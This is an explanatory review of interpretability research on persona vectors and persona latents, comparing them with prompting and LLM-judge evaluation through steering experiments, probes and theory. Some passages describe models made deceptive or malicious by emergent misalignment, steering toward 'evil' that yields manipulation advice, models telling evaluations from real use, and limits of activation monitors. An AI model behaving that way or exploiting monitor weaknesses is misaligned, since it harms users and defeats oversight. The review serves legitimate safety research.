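# Do persona directions in language models add anything beyond contrastive prompts and behavioural tests?

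## What persona directions are and what they are compared with

A persona direction is a direction in a language model's internal activations that corresponds to a character trait, such as sycophancy or malice, or to a style of speaking. Researchers measure activations along these directions to estimate how strongly a model is expressing a trait, and add the directions to the activations to strengthen or weaken the trait. The best-known kind, the persona vector, comes from a 2025 paper by Chen and colleagues. The same year, researchers at OpenAI found another kind, the persona latent, using a method that doesn't start from a list of traits.

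Some people count persona directions among the clearer successes of interpretability, the field that tries to explain models by examining their internals. Others consider them an older technique, representation engineering, under a new name. Either way, it isn't obvious what persona directions add if a short instruction produces the trait and a second model can detect it in the output.

### Activations, directions and steering

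A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At every layer it holds a long list of numbers, called activations, for each token. The list that is carried from layer to layer and updated along the way is called the residual stream. In each layer, an attention block fetches information from earlier tokens and adds its result to the stream, then a feed-forward block, which works on each token separately, adds its own, according to *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of interpretability methods by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026). The stream at any depth is therefore the sum of what all the earlier parts contributed. The model chooses its next token from this sum, so editing the stream changes what the model does, as noted in *VIAS* (2026), a paper on steering models towards several values at once.

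A list of numbers is also a point in a space with one dimension per entry, and a direction is an arrow in that space. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, traces the idea that concepts correspond to directions back to Word2vec, a system in which the vector for "king", minus "man", plus "woman", was close to "queen". Representation engineering later used contrasting prompts to extract directions for honesty and harmlessness from language models. Persona vectors are computed by subtracting one average from another, which was already the basis of a 2024 method called Contrastive Activation Addition. Persona vectors added an automated pipeline that needs only a written description of the trait.

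Two operations do nearly all the work. Projection measures how far an activation $a$ lies along a direction $v$:

$$s = \frac{\langle v, a \rangle}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

The top of the fraction multiplies the two lists entry by entry and sums the results, and the bottom divides by the length of $v$. Steering adds a multiple of the direction to the residual stream $h$ while the model writes:

$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha v$$

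The multiple $\alpha$ is the steering coefficient. Lambert illustrates its scale with a vector for "evil". At 0.5 the model's advice becomes slightly less ethical, at 1.5 it suggests manipulation and deception, and at 2.5 it produces extreme content with apparent enthusiasm. A negative coefficient suppresses the trait. If the coefficient is too large in either direction, the text becomes incoherent, so experimenters have to monitor coherence as well as the trait.

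### The persona-vector pipeline

Several later papers rebuild the original pipeline, and together they describe all its parts. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (Kocielnik, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes what the prompt-writing model produces, and *Steer Like the LLM* (Heyman and Vandeputte, 2026) gives the counts and the filtering rules.

1. A strong language model receives the name and a short description of a trait. It writes five "positive" instructions that call for the trait, five "negative" ones that call for its opposite, forty questions, and a scoring rubric. Twenty questions serve to build the vector and the other twenty to test it.
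2. The target model answers each of the twenty extraction questions under each instruction, ten times over. That makes 5 × 20 × 10 = 1,000 positive responses and 1,000 negative ones.
3. An LLM judge, which is a language model that a researcher prompts to score another model's response, rates every response for the trait and for coherence. Incoherent responses drop out. So do positive responses that failed to show the trait and negative responses that showed it anyway.
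4. For each surviving response, the experimenter averages the residual stream over the response tokens at a given layer.
5. The mean of the negative group, subtracted from the mean of the positive group, is the persona vector for that layer. Researchers usually keep the layer where steering works best.

One of the standard questions for "evil" asks what to do with a neighbour's lost wallet full of cash. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of an evil answer, which is to keep the money and return the empty wallet. A thousand answers like this go into one average, and a thousand decent ones go into another.

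A simplified vector for risk-taking, built by Kocielnik and colleagues, illustrates why the filter matters. They used one fixed set of twelve questions, with one response per prompt and no judge. When asked about a free afternoon, one model described going skateboarding under the bold persona and reading something from a reputable source under the cautious one. But another model replied that an AI has no free time, and the averages included these non-answers too. Several questions also concerned deadlines and planning, so the "risk" contrast was partly a contrast between disorganised and organised people. Yet steering along the vector raised the model's self-reported conscientiousness, together with every other trait on the questionnaire.

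In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) applied the same method to 275 roles, from "gamer" to "oracle", with 240 questions and 1,200 responses per role. They subtracted the average role from the model's default behaviour to get a direction that measures how far the model has moved from its usual assistant character. The model that writes the prompts can be small, since *PERSONA* (2026) got effective vectors from instructions written by a model with about one billion parameters.

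### A worked example in two dimensions

Real residual streams have thousands of dimensions, but two are enough to see the mechanics. Suppose the trait-showing responses average to the point (5, 3) and the responses without the trait average to (2, −1). The persona vector is the difference:

$$v = (5, 3) - (2, -1) = (3, 4)$$

Its length is $\sqrt{9 + 16} = 5$.

A new response has the activation (4, 2), so its projection is (3 × 4 + 4 × 2) / 5 = 4. To judge whether 4 is high, we compare it with the projections of the two averages, which are 5.4 for the trait-showing one and 0.4 for the other. The halfway point is 2.9, so the new response is on the trait side.

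Steering with a coefficient of 0.5 moves the activation to (4, 2) + 0.5 × (3, 4) = (5.5, 4), which raises the projection to 6.5, above the average for responses that show the trait. A coefficient of −0.5 moves it to (2.5, 0), where the projection is 1.5.

The example also shows that a projection discards information. The activation (0, 5) also has a projection of exactly 4, though it is far from (4, 2). Differences at right angles to the vector don't affect the projection, and in a space with thousands of dimensions almost every direction is nearly at right angles to it. Two responses with the same "sycophancy score" may therefore have little else in common.

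### The rivals are also the ingredients

The pipeline for making a persona vector uses an instruction that already produces the trait and a judge that already detects it, so these are the obvious things to compare the vector with. An experiment that shows only that the vector steers the model better than no intervention leaves open whether the vector adds anything beyond them, since the instruction also steers better than no intervention.

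This dependence can be a handicap. Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, tried to extract "evil" from gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model. The model refused whenever the word appeared in the instruction, so there were no positive responses to average. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) reports a milder version of the problem. Its pipeline uses unfiltered responses when fewer than five pass the judge's filter on either side, which happened only for "evil". This matters because malice is among the traits safety researchers most want to measure, and deployed products use safety-trained models.

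However, a vector's effect does not depend entirely on how well prompting elicits the trait. Zeng and colleagues took an "evil" vector from a fine-tuned variant of gpt-oss-20b and added it to the original model. This produced the trait, which prompting had failed to elicit, though some refusals remained in the model's written reasoning. Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted vectors at many points during a model's training. At some early points, the model only occasionally acted out a trait when asked, yet the vectors from those points could steer as strongly as later ones. A model has to produce some examples of a trait for a vector to be built, but how often it succeeds seems to matter less.

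### Emergent misalignment and persona latents

The second route to a persona direction came from research on emergent misalignment, which is broad harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on narrow bad data. Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that fine-tuning a model on insecure code made it deceptive and malicious on unrelated topics, even though nothing in the prompts suggested that anyone wanted insecure code. According to *Follow the Gradient* (2026), models did not change in this way when they were trained on secure code, or on insecure code that the prompts framed as teaching material. In the OpenAI study *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) reproduced the effect with wrong advice about health, law and other subjects. When they asked a GPT-4o model trained on incorrect car-maintenance advice for quick ways to make money,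 its list began with robbing a bank.

Nobody who fine-tunes a model on car repair would think to extract an "evil" vector first. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) offers a way to look for changes without naming them in advance. It is a network that researchers train, without labels, to rewrite activations as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary of directions. For an activation $x$ it computes a list of strengths $z$, one for each dictionary entry, and a reconstruction $\hat{x}$ from those strengths. Zhang and colleagues give the usual training objective, here with $z$ for the strengths:

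$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

The first term penalizes poor reconstruction, the second penalizes using many entries at once, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. The dictionary typically has 16 to 128 times as many entries as the residual stream has dimensions. Each entry, or latent, has its own direction, which can be used for steering in the same way as a persona vector. The objective includes no traits, so a latent becomes a "persona latent" only when somebody looks at what activates it and decides that it represents a character or a way of speaking.

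The hard part is finding the right latent among the 2.1 million in the OpenAI dictionary. Wang and colleagues used model diffing, which compares a model's activations before and after fine-tuning. They ran both versions on 44 test prompts, ranked the latents by how much their average activation had risen, and kept the top 1,000. They then steered the original model with each of these. Ten latents controlled misalignment most strongly while keeping incoherence tolerable. One of them, a "toxic persona" latent, has since become the standard example.

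This procedure is only partly label-free, because it still relies on a language-model judge and human readers, though they come in later than they do for persona vectors. A GPT-4o grader decided which steered responses counted as misaligned, and people, with another model's help, interpreted each latent by reading the texts that most activated it. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) similarly ranks features by how far they shifted, then chooses by hand among their written explanations, preferring those about jailbreaks, toxic content or mockery.

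### Linear probes and how to score a detector

A linear probe is a linear classifier that researchers train on activations with labelled examples. It also gives a direction, which people often treat as interchangeable with the difference in means that yields a persona vector, but the two can differ. In the worked example, suppose the first coordinate has a typical spread of three units within each group and the second has a spread of only one. The difference in means is still (3, 4). For bell-shaped groups, the direction that best separates them is found by dividing each entry by its squared spread, which gives roughly (0.33, 4). A probe trained on enough data will also rely almost entirely on the second coordinate.

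*Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) shows this in detectors of harmful requests. With 100 examples per class, the probe and the difference in means pointed almost the same way, with a cosine similarity of 0.975, where 1 means identical directions. With 2,000 examples, the similarity fell to 0.32. The probe trained on 2,000 examples also detected harmful requests better, with an AUROC of 0.806 against 0.741 for the difference in means at the same layer.

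AUROC is the chance that a detector scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Papers in this area commonly report it, but it can make a detector look better than it is. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026), a monitor that combined activations with observable signals reached an AUROC of 0.957, but it caught only 64% of positive cases when the alarm threshold was set for a 5% false-alarm rate.

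### Four ways to add something

People who argue about whether persona directions "add anything" often mean different things by the phrase. It has at least four meanings, and a direction can add something in one sense without doing so in the others.

The simplest way for a persona direction to add something is to do the same task better than a prompt or behavioural test, either by producing more of the trait or by detecting it with fewer errors. A fair test of steering has to hold coherence equal, because a large enough coefficient can produce more of the trait while making the text worse. Heyman and Vandeputte therefore adjust the coefficient until the steered responses are as coherent as the prompted ones before comparing trait scores.

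A direction could also do the same job with less computation. Once a vector exists, reading it takes one projection on activations the model has already computed, while a judge has to process the whole conversation again. Most of the evidence concerns supervised probes. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) found that probes matched or beat language-model monitors of around one billion parameters with orders of magnitude less computation. In preliminary tests in *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025), a linear probe with 5,377 parameters outperformed much larger language models at flagging harmful prompts. Persona vectors should take just as little computation to read, but they have to be set up first. Zeng and colleagues put an exhaustive sweep over layers and steering strengths at about 10 GPU-hours per trait, while writing a prompt takes a minute.

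Comparisons of cost and accuracy both assume that the outputs contain the answer. The more ambitious hope is that directions remain useful when outputs are uninformative, either because the model has not written anything yet or because what it writes is misleading. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) makes the general case that safety measures based on behaviour are weak against a model that behaves well only for show. Activations and answers do sometimes disagree. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) tested whether models can tell an evaluation from ordinary use. For one model with a billion parameters, a probe reached an AUROC of 0.873, while the model's own answers were right 50.8% of the time, which is about chance. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because the probe learned from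 labelled examples, and a separate classifier reading the same prompts might have done equally well without the model's activations.

Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, call this kind of problem the elicitation confounder: an internal tool appears to help, when better questioning would have got the same result. They also put a ceiling on the possible benefit. Let $D$ be a record of the model's past answers, $V$ its own explanation of them, $W$ the reading from the internal tool, and $Y$ the model's decision on a new input $X$. The most that $W$ can add to the accuracy of the best possible predictor is

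$$\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\, I(Y; W \mid D, V, X)}$$

where $I$ measures how much information $W$ carries about $Y$ once everything else is known. If the outputs already settle the matter, the tool adds nothing, however accurate it is by itself. Zhong and colleagues then trained 720 small models on hidden decision rules and gave an automated investigator ten example decisions from each. When the models explained themselves honestly, questioning them did at least as well as every internal method. When the explanations were missing or false, methods that trace the influence of each input on the output improved accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points. Sparse autoencoders gave no reliable benefit. The hidden rules concerned things like which car to buy, so this says little about character traits directly, but it sets the standard that a test of persona directions ought to meet.

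Lastly, a direction might reveal something about the model that outputs do not, even if nobody can use it to control or monitor the model. Moskvoretskii and colleagues found that persona vectors form within the first 0.22% of one model's pretraining and still steer the finished chat model, which suggests that later training adjusts characters already present. Output tests alone probably could not establish that. Kocielnik and colleagues found that directions built from descriptions of a risk-taking person changed how models rated themselves in 31 of 40 comparisons, but changed the risks they took in none. A questionnaire and a gambling task can show that a model's self-ratings don't match its behaviour, but not whether the same internal direction underlies both.

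Claims of this sort need to be checked against directions that have no meaning. In *Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?*, Herrmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) tracked eight persona vectors, with names like "planner" and "verifier", while models worked through exam questions, and used the projections to predict whether the answer would be correct. The predictions were decent, but projections onto random vectors did about as well. The advantage of the named directions was that people could interpret the results, for instance that a model whose "monitor" direction is still active at the end tends to be wrong. However, the active direction only weakly matched what the model was visibly doing in the text, and beat a simple guess based on label frequencies in only two of four models, so the names may not be accurate either.

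## Theory: is a persona vector more than a stored prompt?

A persona vector is the average change that a set of instructions makes to a model's activations over many responses, so it looks like a prompt in another format. If it is nothing more, anyone who can write the prompt has little use for the vector, and we learn little about how the model works from the vector's trait name. The method's history gives this view some support, since researchers were turning contrasts between prompts into vectors well before anyone called the result a persona vector.

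### From one pair of words to an automated pipeline

Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) built an early and very simple version, activation addition, from a single pair of prompts in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*. They ran a model on "Love" and on "Hate", subtracted the "Hate" activations from the "Love" activations at a chosen layer, and added a multiple of the difference to the activations near the start of a new prompt. The model then continued "I hate you because" with a declaration of love instead of an insult. With a similar vector for weddings, added at the best layer, more than 90% of GPT-2-XL's continuations contained wedding-related words, compared with about 2% without it.

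In *Representation Engineering*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) developed this kind of trick into a research programme for reading concepts from a model's activations and controlling the model through them. To find a direction for a behaviour such as honesty, they gave a model contrasting instructions and recorded its activations at each token of the response. They usually extracted the direction with principal component analysis, which finds the line along which a set of points varies most, but listed the difference between group averages as another option.

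Contrastive Activation Addition followed in December 2023 and was published at a conference in 2024. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) averaged the difference in activations over hundreds of pairs to reduce the noise from a single pair. Both members of a pair contained the same multiple-choice question and differed only in the answer letter at the end. The researchers then added the average difference at every token after the user's prompt.

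The persona vector method takes its contrasting instructions and its use of response-token activations from Zou and colleagues, and its averaging and steering rule from Contrastive Activation Addition. The automated pipeline was new, as was adding the vector during fine-tuning and removing it afterwards so that the weights absorb less of the trait. Zou and colleagues had done something related in 2023, when they trained small add-on weight matrices to move a model's activations along a contrast, but they aimed to instil a change rather than prevent one.

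### The repackaging charge

*Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models*, a survey from February 2025, already defined its field as showing a network pairs of contrasting inputs, extracting the differences and using them to steer. Persona vectors fit that definition, so one objection is that they deserve little credit as a new method. The stronger objection is that a persona vector is a degraded copy of the prompt. Averaging removes everything specific to a particular question or sentence, so on this view the vector should work at best as well as the original prompt.

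Zou and colleagues compared a fixed vector with one recomputed for every input by running that input under both contrasting prompts and taking the difference in activations. The recomputed vector controlled the model much more strongly. So steering improved as it came closer to actual prompting, and the stronger method still required the model to process both prompts.

Defenders can reply that the prompt is only how the researcher finds the direction. Averaging removes the effects of particular wordings, and the researcher can then strengthen, weaken or reverse the resulting direction by changing one number. Turner and colleagues point out that a token, by contrast, is either in the prompt or not. This difference is smaller than it sounds, because an instruction can also ask for a little or a lot of a trait. Turner and colleagues also speculate that vectors might produce behaviour that no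 prompt elicits. For example, if the training data contain eloquent poets and awkward mathematicians but no eloquent mathematicians, a model that imitates the data accurately will treat eloquent mathematics as improbable whatever the prompt. Adding a vector for each ability might still activate both at once.

Panickssery and colleagues compared vectors with system prompts on Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters. The vector alone produced more of the target behaviour than the prompt alone for four of seven behaviours, and adding the vector to the prompt increased it for five. For corrigibility, which here means agreeing to be modified, the average probability of the matching answer was 0.57 with no intervention, 0.79 with the prompt, 0.83 with the vector and 0.93 with both. For sycophancy, though, the vector slightly lowered the score while the prompt raised it. The test questions also had the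 same format as the ones used to build the vectors, which probably helped the vectors. Adding a second prompt would also be expected to increase the behaviour, so the gains from combining the two don't refute the claim that a vector is only a stored prompt.

Directions can be used to read a model as well as to steer it. Zou and colleagues tested a truthfulness direction on questions that invite common misconceptions. A 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model gave the correct answer the highest probability 30% of the time. Choosing answers by their position along the direction raised accuracy to as much as 70%. But asking the model to rate each answer's truthfulness in words reached 59%, so most of the direction's apparent advantage came from comparing it with a poor way of asking.

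### A prompt's effect as a change in activations

Heyman and Vandeputte make the comparison between prompting and steering exact. Take a plain prompt $x$ and a version $x'$ that also instructs the model to be sycophantic. Let the model respond to $x'$, then feed the same response through it twice, once after each prompt. At response token $i$ and a given layer, the activations differ by some amount $\Delta_i$:

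$$A_i(x') = A_i(x) + \Delta_i$$

This is true by definition, because $\Delta_i$ is the change the instruction caused. In this sense, every prompt is a form of activation steering that the model itself carries out.

Ordinary steering replaces $\Delta_i$ with $\alpha v$, the same vector at every token. For this to reproduce the prompt's effect, the changes must all lie along $v$, so that $\Delta_i = c_i v$ for some number $c_i$. They must also have the same size and sign at every token, so that each $c_i$ equals $\alpha$.

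Heyman and Vandeputte found that when they prompted Llama-3.2-3B to be sycophantic, the instruction barely changed the activations at some tokens and changed them strongly at others. The largest changes came at the boundaries between sentences and at branching points, where the response could turn towards flattery or away from it. This makes sense because, in a transformer, information about the instruction reaches later tokens only through attention, which carries more of it to some tokens than to others. Little of it is needed in the middle of a stock phrase, where a sycophant and an honest critic would mostly write the same next word.

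A constant vector averages out this variation between tokens. Suppose an instruction shifts three consecutive tokens by $0.1v$, $1.2v$ and $0.2v$, and the second token is where the behaviour is decided. The average shift is $0.5v$, so a constant vector of that size shifts the first and third tokens too much and the second by less than half the required amount. A larger coefficient corrects the second token but makes the error on the other two worse, which may partly explain why strong steering damages coherence.

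The remedy is to let the coefficient depend on the activation at each token:

$$A_i \leftarrow A_i + \alpha\,\lambda(A_i)\,v, \qquad \lambda(A_i) = \max(0,\; w \cdot A_i + b)$$

The weights $w$ and $b$ and the vector $v$ are all trained on responses where prompting succeeded. The overall coefficient $\alpha$ still sets the strength, and $\lambda$ determines where to apply it.

Heyman and Vandeputte measured how closely each method imitates a prompt by dividing its error by the size of the prompt's effect, so an error of 1 is as bad as no steering. Adding a constant vector at a single layer gave an error above 1 at that layer but below 1 at later layers, so the later layers seem to correct part of the mismatch. Token-specific steering at all layers, trained to match the prompt's activations, had a much lower error. From layer 10 onwards, it matched the activations under the original instruction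 more closely than rewordings of that instruction did. It also generally steers better, as the controlled tests in the next section show.

The single-direction assumption works better for traits than for arbitrary instructions. For several kinds of formatting instruction, training hardly reduced the error, which suggests that one direction can't represent what those prompts do. A trait like sycophancy is apparently closer to a single adjustable quantity. This supports persona vectors, although the test used trained directions rather than plain differences in means.

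### Replacing the persona text

If a persona vector were a stored prompt, replacing the persona text in a prompt with the vector would produce the same answer. *As X, Do Y* (Xu, 2026) tests a version of this with prompts such as "As a senior software engineer, review this design". For each pairing of persona and task, Xu ran four prompts: a neutral one, one with only the persona, one with only the task, and one with both. Subtracting the neutral prompt's activations from those of the other three gives a persona effect $\Delta_X$, a task effect $\Delta_Y$ and a joint effect $\Delta_{XY}$.

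Near the start of the answer, the joint effect of persona and task was close to the sum $\Delta_X + \Delta_Y$, at least in the early and middle layers. Xu replaced the real activation with this sum and measured how much the predictions for the next ten tokens changed, using KL divergence, which is 0 when two sets of next-token probabilities are identical and grows as they differ. With multi-sentence personas in the two-billion-parameter Gemma-2 model, the median divergence was 0.23 for replacement at the last prompt token and 0.06 for replacement at either of the first two answer tokens.

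But the persona text was still in the prompt during this test. When Xu replaced it with "a thoughtful person" and inserted the stored sum at the last prompt token, this restored very little of the persona's effect, and the median divergence from the full-persona answer fell only from 3.05 to 2.84. Inserting the activation from the full prompt reduced it only to 2.64, and inserting the stored sum at several layers together reduced it to 2.81 at best.

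A second experiment suggests why. Xu counted answers that contained words typical of the persona, such as "single point of failure" for the engineer. With the persona text in the prompt, 16 of 24 answers contained such words, but only one did without it. When Xu kept the text but subtracted the persona effect at the last prompt token, 15 of 24 still did. The model attends to the persona text throughout its answer, so a change at one token neither supplies the persona nor removes it.

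This rules out storing a persona in one activation, but not in a persona vector added at every response token. Even inserting the real activation recovered only about 13% of the gap, so most of the failure comes from where Xu inserted the vector rather than from the vector's quality. Adding a vector throughout the response could replace the repeated lookups, which fits Heyman and Vandeputte's success with steering at all tokens and layers. Xu's personas were also whole characters with professional habits, such as an engineer, and one direction may capture a single trait much better.

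### Two ways to shift the same odds

A vector and a prompt might change the same underlying quantity, even if they act on the model differently. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2025) proposes that both change how strongly a model believes that a concept, such as a psychopathic persona, applies. In its Bayesian account, steering changes the prior (the belief before any evidence), while examples in the prompt add evidence.

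They asked Llama-3.1-8B whether it would say various statements, after showing it up to 128 question-and-answer pairs that matched a persona. Let $P$ be the probability of a persona-matching answer, $N$ the number of examples and $\alpha$ the steering coefficient. Their model is

$$\log \frac{P}{1-P} = b + a\alpha + \gamma N^{k}$$

where $b$ is the starting belief, $a$ and $\gamma$ set the strength of each influence, and $k$ is less than 1 because each further example counts for less. Steering and examples simply add up on this scale.

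As a made-up example, let $b = -4$, $\gamma = 0.5$ and $k = 0.5$. Without steering, the model reaches even odds when $0.5\sqrt{N} = 4$, which takes 64 examples. If steering contributes 2, the examples have to supply the other 2, which takes only 16, or 48 fewer.

The same arithmetic helps explain a complaint in *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) that a constant vector does not adjust for how much of the behaviour the context has already produced. Adding 2 to the log-odds raises a probability of 2% to about 13%, but it raises 50% to 88%, so a fixed coefficient has a different visible effect in each context even if it always changes the log-odds by the same amount.

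Across five persona datasets, the formula's predictions correlated at 0.98 with the model's behaviour at steering strengths not used to fit it. Its predictions of how many examples would make the persona take over correlated at 0.97 with the observed numbers. This is good evidence that a vector and a set of examples are largely interchangeable for yes-or-no questions about a persona, which favours the repackaging view.

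These results may not generalize. The experiments covered only concepts with two states and vectors from Contrastive Activation Addition, and the formula describes average behaviour within a limited range of coefficients. In some models, such as phi-4-mini-instruct, steering had no clear effect. The prompts contained examples of the persona rather than instructions to adopt it. Bigelow and colleagues also report that vectors built from prompts with several examples steered less strongly than vectors of equal length built from a single question. One would expect the opposite if the vector stored the persuasive content of the prompt.

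### Many directions with the same effect

Suppose a vector does steer the model towards a trait. It's tempting to conclude that this direction is the model's representation of the trait. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that steering can't establish this. For small changes, adding $v$ at one layer changes the output scores by $Jv$, where $J$ is a table of how much each output score responds to each entry of the activation. If there is some direction $v_0$ that the later layers ignore, so that $Jv_0 = 0$, then

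$$J(v + v_0) = Jv + Jv_0 = Jv$$

The vector $v$ plus any multiple of $v_0$ has the same effect on the output as $v$ alone, so no behavioural test can show which of these vectors is the right one.

A vector that steers well may still be a poor detector. Take the persona vector (3, 4) from the worked example, and suppose that later layers ignore movement along (4, −3), which is at right angles to it. Then steering with (3, 4) has the same effect as steering with the sum of the two, (7, 1), so no steering experiment could distinguish them. But the activation (0, 5) has a projection of 4 on (3, 4) and only about 0.7 on (7, 1). A monitor with a threshold between those values would flag the response as showing the trait if it used the first vector, but not if it used the second.

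Venkatesh and Kurapath's algebra is sound, but their experiments support a narrower conclusion than the one they draw. They steered two models towards five traits, including politeness and truthfulness, then added a random vector at right angles to the steering vector. Adding it changed the trait classifiers' scores by an average of 0.12 standard deviations in Llama-3.1-8B and 0.13 in Qwen2.5-3B. Differences under 0.2 conventionally count as negligible.

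The added vectors did change the output, however. For truthfulness in Qwen, steering moved the next-token scores by a distance of 113, and adding the perpendicular vector moved them by a further 118. The later layers therefore responded to these directions, and only the trait classifier was insensitive to them. Venkatesh and Kurapath note that replacing the steering vector with an unrelated random one moved the scores even further, and that in Qwen the perpendicular change was about 0.7 times as large. Geometry alone predicts this ratio, because adding a perpendicular vector of equal length moves the activation by one length, while swapping in an unrelated vector moves it by about $\sqrt{2}$ lengths, and $1/\sqrt{2}$ is about 0.71. The ratios for Llama were lower, between 0.47 and 0.68, so geometry may not fully explain them.

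They also compared each difference in means with a vector from principal component analysis. For sentiment in Llama, the two vectors pointed in substantially opposite directions, with a cosine similarity of −0.54, yet produced similar sentiment scores. This could mean that very different directions are equivalent, or that neither vector moved the score much.

A trait score still doesn't identify a unique direction. Likewise, many different prompts make a model sycophantic, and nobody regards any one of them as the model's representation of sycophancy.

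### From a handle to an explanation

Turner and colleagues argue that steering establishes causality, at least in the contexts they examined. Steering shows that pushing activations along the vector causes the behaviour, but not that the model uses that direction when the behaviour arises without steering. A vector has to pass harder tests before it can explain the behaviour.

The most basic control is a random vector of equal length, which checks whether any push of that size would have the same effect. Papers should run this test, but it is easy to pass. In a residual stream with 4,096 dimensions, the cosine similarity between a random vector and any given direction is typically around 1/64, so a random vector has almost no component along any trait's direction. Tougher controls are a vector for a different trait and a vector built from the same responses with the labels shuffled. The risk-taking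 vector that also raised self-reported conscientiousness would easily have passed the random-vector test, even though it was not specific to risk. Readings need the same controls as steering, as the exam-question study by Herrmann and colleagues showed.

Zou and colleagues set out a fuller scheme in 2023, borrowed partly from neuroscience and genetics. A correlation between direction and trait is the weakest evidence, and manipulation by steering is better. Removing the direction tests whether the behaviour needs it:

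$$h \leftarrow h - \frac{\langle h, v \rangle}{\lVert v \rVert^2}\, v$$

If the trait disappears, the experimenter can restore only that component and see whether the trait returns. Their own experiments were mostly correlations and manipulations. For persona vectors, the most informative test would prompt a model to be sycophantic and remove the vector from every response token. If the model were still sycophantic, the prompt would be able to cause sycophancy without the vector. Xu's subtraction was a weak form of this test because it changed only one token.

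An explanation should also predict behaviour that nobody used to construct it. Bigelow and colleagues successfully predicted takeover points, but only for new steering strengths on familiar questions. Predicting behaviour in a different kind of situation is harder. Kocielnik and colleagues' risk-taking directions failed here, because they changed the model's self-ratings but not its choices.

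## Controlled tests: persona vectors against prompts for producing a trait

Even if a persona vector explains nothing, it would be worth using if it made a model sycophantic more reliably than an instruction does, or with less damage to the text. Several groups have compared vectors and prompts directly. The standard persona vector usually does worse than a prompt, often by a wide margin, while vectors trained to imitate prompted responses do about as well as prompts.

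### Why coherence has to be equal

A persona vector's trait score depends on the steering coefficient, so there is no single score to compare with a prompt's. A high coefficient can also damage the text.

Standard benchmarks can miss the damage that steering does to a model's writing. In *Steering at the Source*, Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) steered two models along persona vectors strongly enough to make their text incoherent. For five of six personas, scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, still fell by no more than 0.5%.

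Heyman and Vandeputte match the coherence of steered and prompted text directly, using an LLM judge's score from 0 to 100. They raise the steering coefficient when the steered text is more coherent and lower it when it is less coherent. For example, if a vector scores 25 for the trait at a coherence of 92 and 35 at a coherence of 88, they estimate that it would score 30 at a coherence of 90.

The test used three models with three to eight billion parameters and the pipeline's 20 test questions. The scores below are averages over three traits: evil, sycophancy and hallucination.

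| Method, at the coherence of prompting | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard persona vector, one layer | 28.9 | 30.2 | 34.8 |
| Trained vector, one layer | 57.4 | 50.1 | 48.8 |
| Trained vector, one layer, strength varies by token | 66.8 | 74.7 | 60.9 |
| Trained vectors, all layers | 95.8 | 91.3 | 83.6 |
| Trained vectors, all layers, strength varies by token | 92.5 | 96.4 | 83.9 |
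| Prompt | 91.5 | 95.7 | 71.6 |

If Heyman and Vandeputte had not matched the standard vector to the prompt's coherence, the vector would have scored slightly higher than the prompt on Qwen. It scored 74.8 against the prompt's 71.6 when they let coherence drop to 80, but less than half as much at the prompt's own coherence. On the two Llama models, the vector scored lower than the prompt at both coherence levels, with 46.1 and 49.8 at a coherence of 80.

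The coherence rubric is slightly awkward because it gives its top score only to answers without hallucinations, and hallucinating is one of the three traits. But the same rubric applies to both prompts and vectors, and this problem could hardly explain gaps of 37 to 65 points.

### Vectors trained on prompted responses

The trained vectors in the table come from the procedure in the previous section, which adjusts a vector until the steered activations resemble those under a prompt. At a single layer, a trained vector scores 14 to 29 points higher than the standard persona vector. Letting the strength vary by token adds another 9 to 25 points. Steering at every layer gives the largest gain, and varying the strength by token then makes little difference. This is consistent with an instruction affecting the model at many layers, since a vector at one layer would have to reproduce all of those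 effects at once.

Vectors can outscore the prompts used to generate their training data, partly because that data includes only coherent responses in which the prompt worked, while the prompt's own score includes its failures. The advantage is largest for Qwen, where prompting did worst. The experimenters could also tune a vector's strength after training, whereas they used the pipeline's instructions unchanged. A search for better instructions might close the gap, which is under five points for the Llama models.

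These vectors are a compressed record of successful prompting, so somebody still has to write the prompts and generate the responses. They may also be worse as explanations, because the two all-layer methods learned vectors with little similarity to each other, even at layers where both closely reproduced the prompt's effect.

### Adding a vector to a prompt

Developers can use prompts and vectors together. The best evidence on combining them concerns formatting rather than character. Heyman and Vandeputte tested twelve kinds of instruction, such as avoiding commas or answering in capitals, on four models. Prompts alone produced the right format 72.5%, 66.8%, 61.8% and 85.7% of the time. Adding a trained single-layer vector whose strength varied by token raised this to 89.8%, 83.2%, 85.5% and 93.1%. Coherence fell by six points in one model and by four or less in the others.

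A constant single-layer vector did almost nothing by itself in three of the four models. In Phi-3-mini, for instance, the right format appeared 11.6% of the time with the vector and 11.9% without it. But using the same vector together with the prompt raised the success rate from 72.5% to 78.9%, and the other models improved too. A vector can apparently reinforce an instruction even when it can't produce the behaviour by itself.

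Some of these instructions contain a number, such as how many sections to write, which one vector for "sections" can't specify. When Heyman and Vandeputte left out the instruction types with such details, all-layer vectors beat the prompt in three of the four models.

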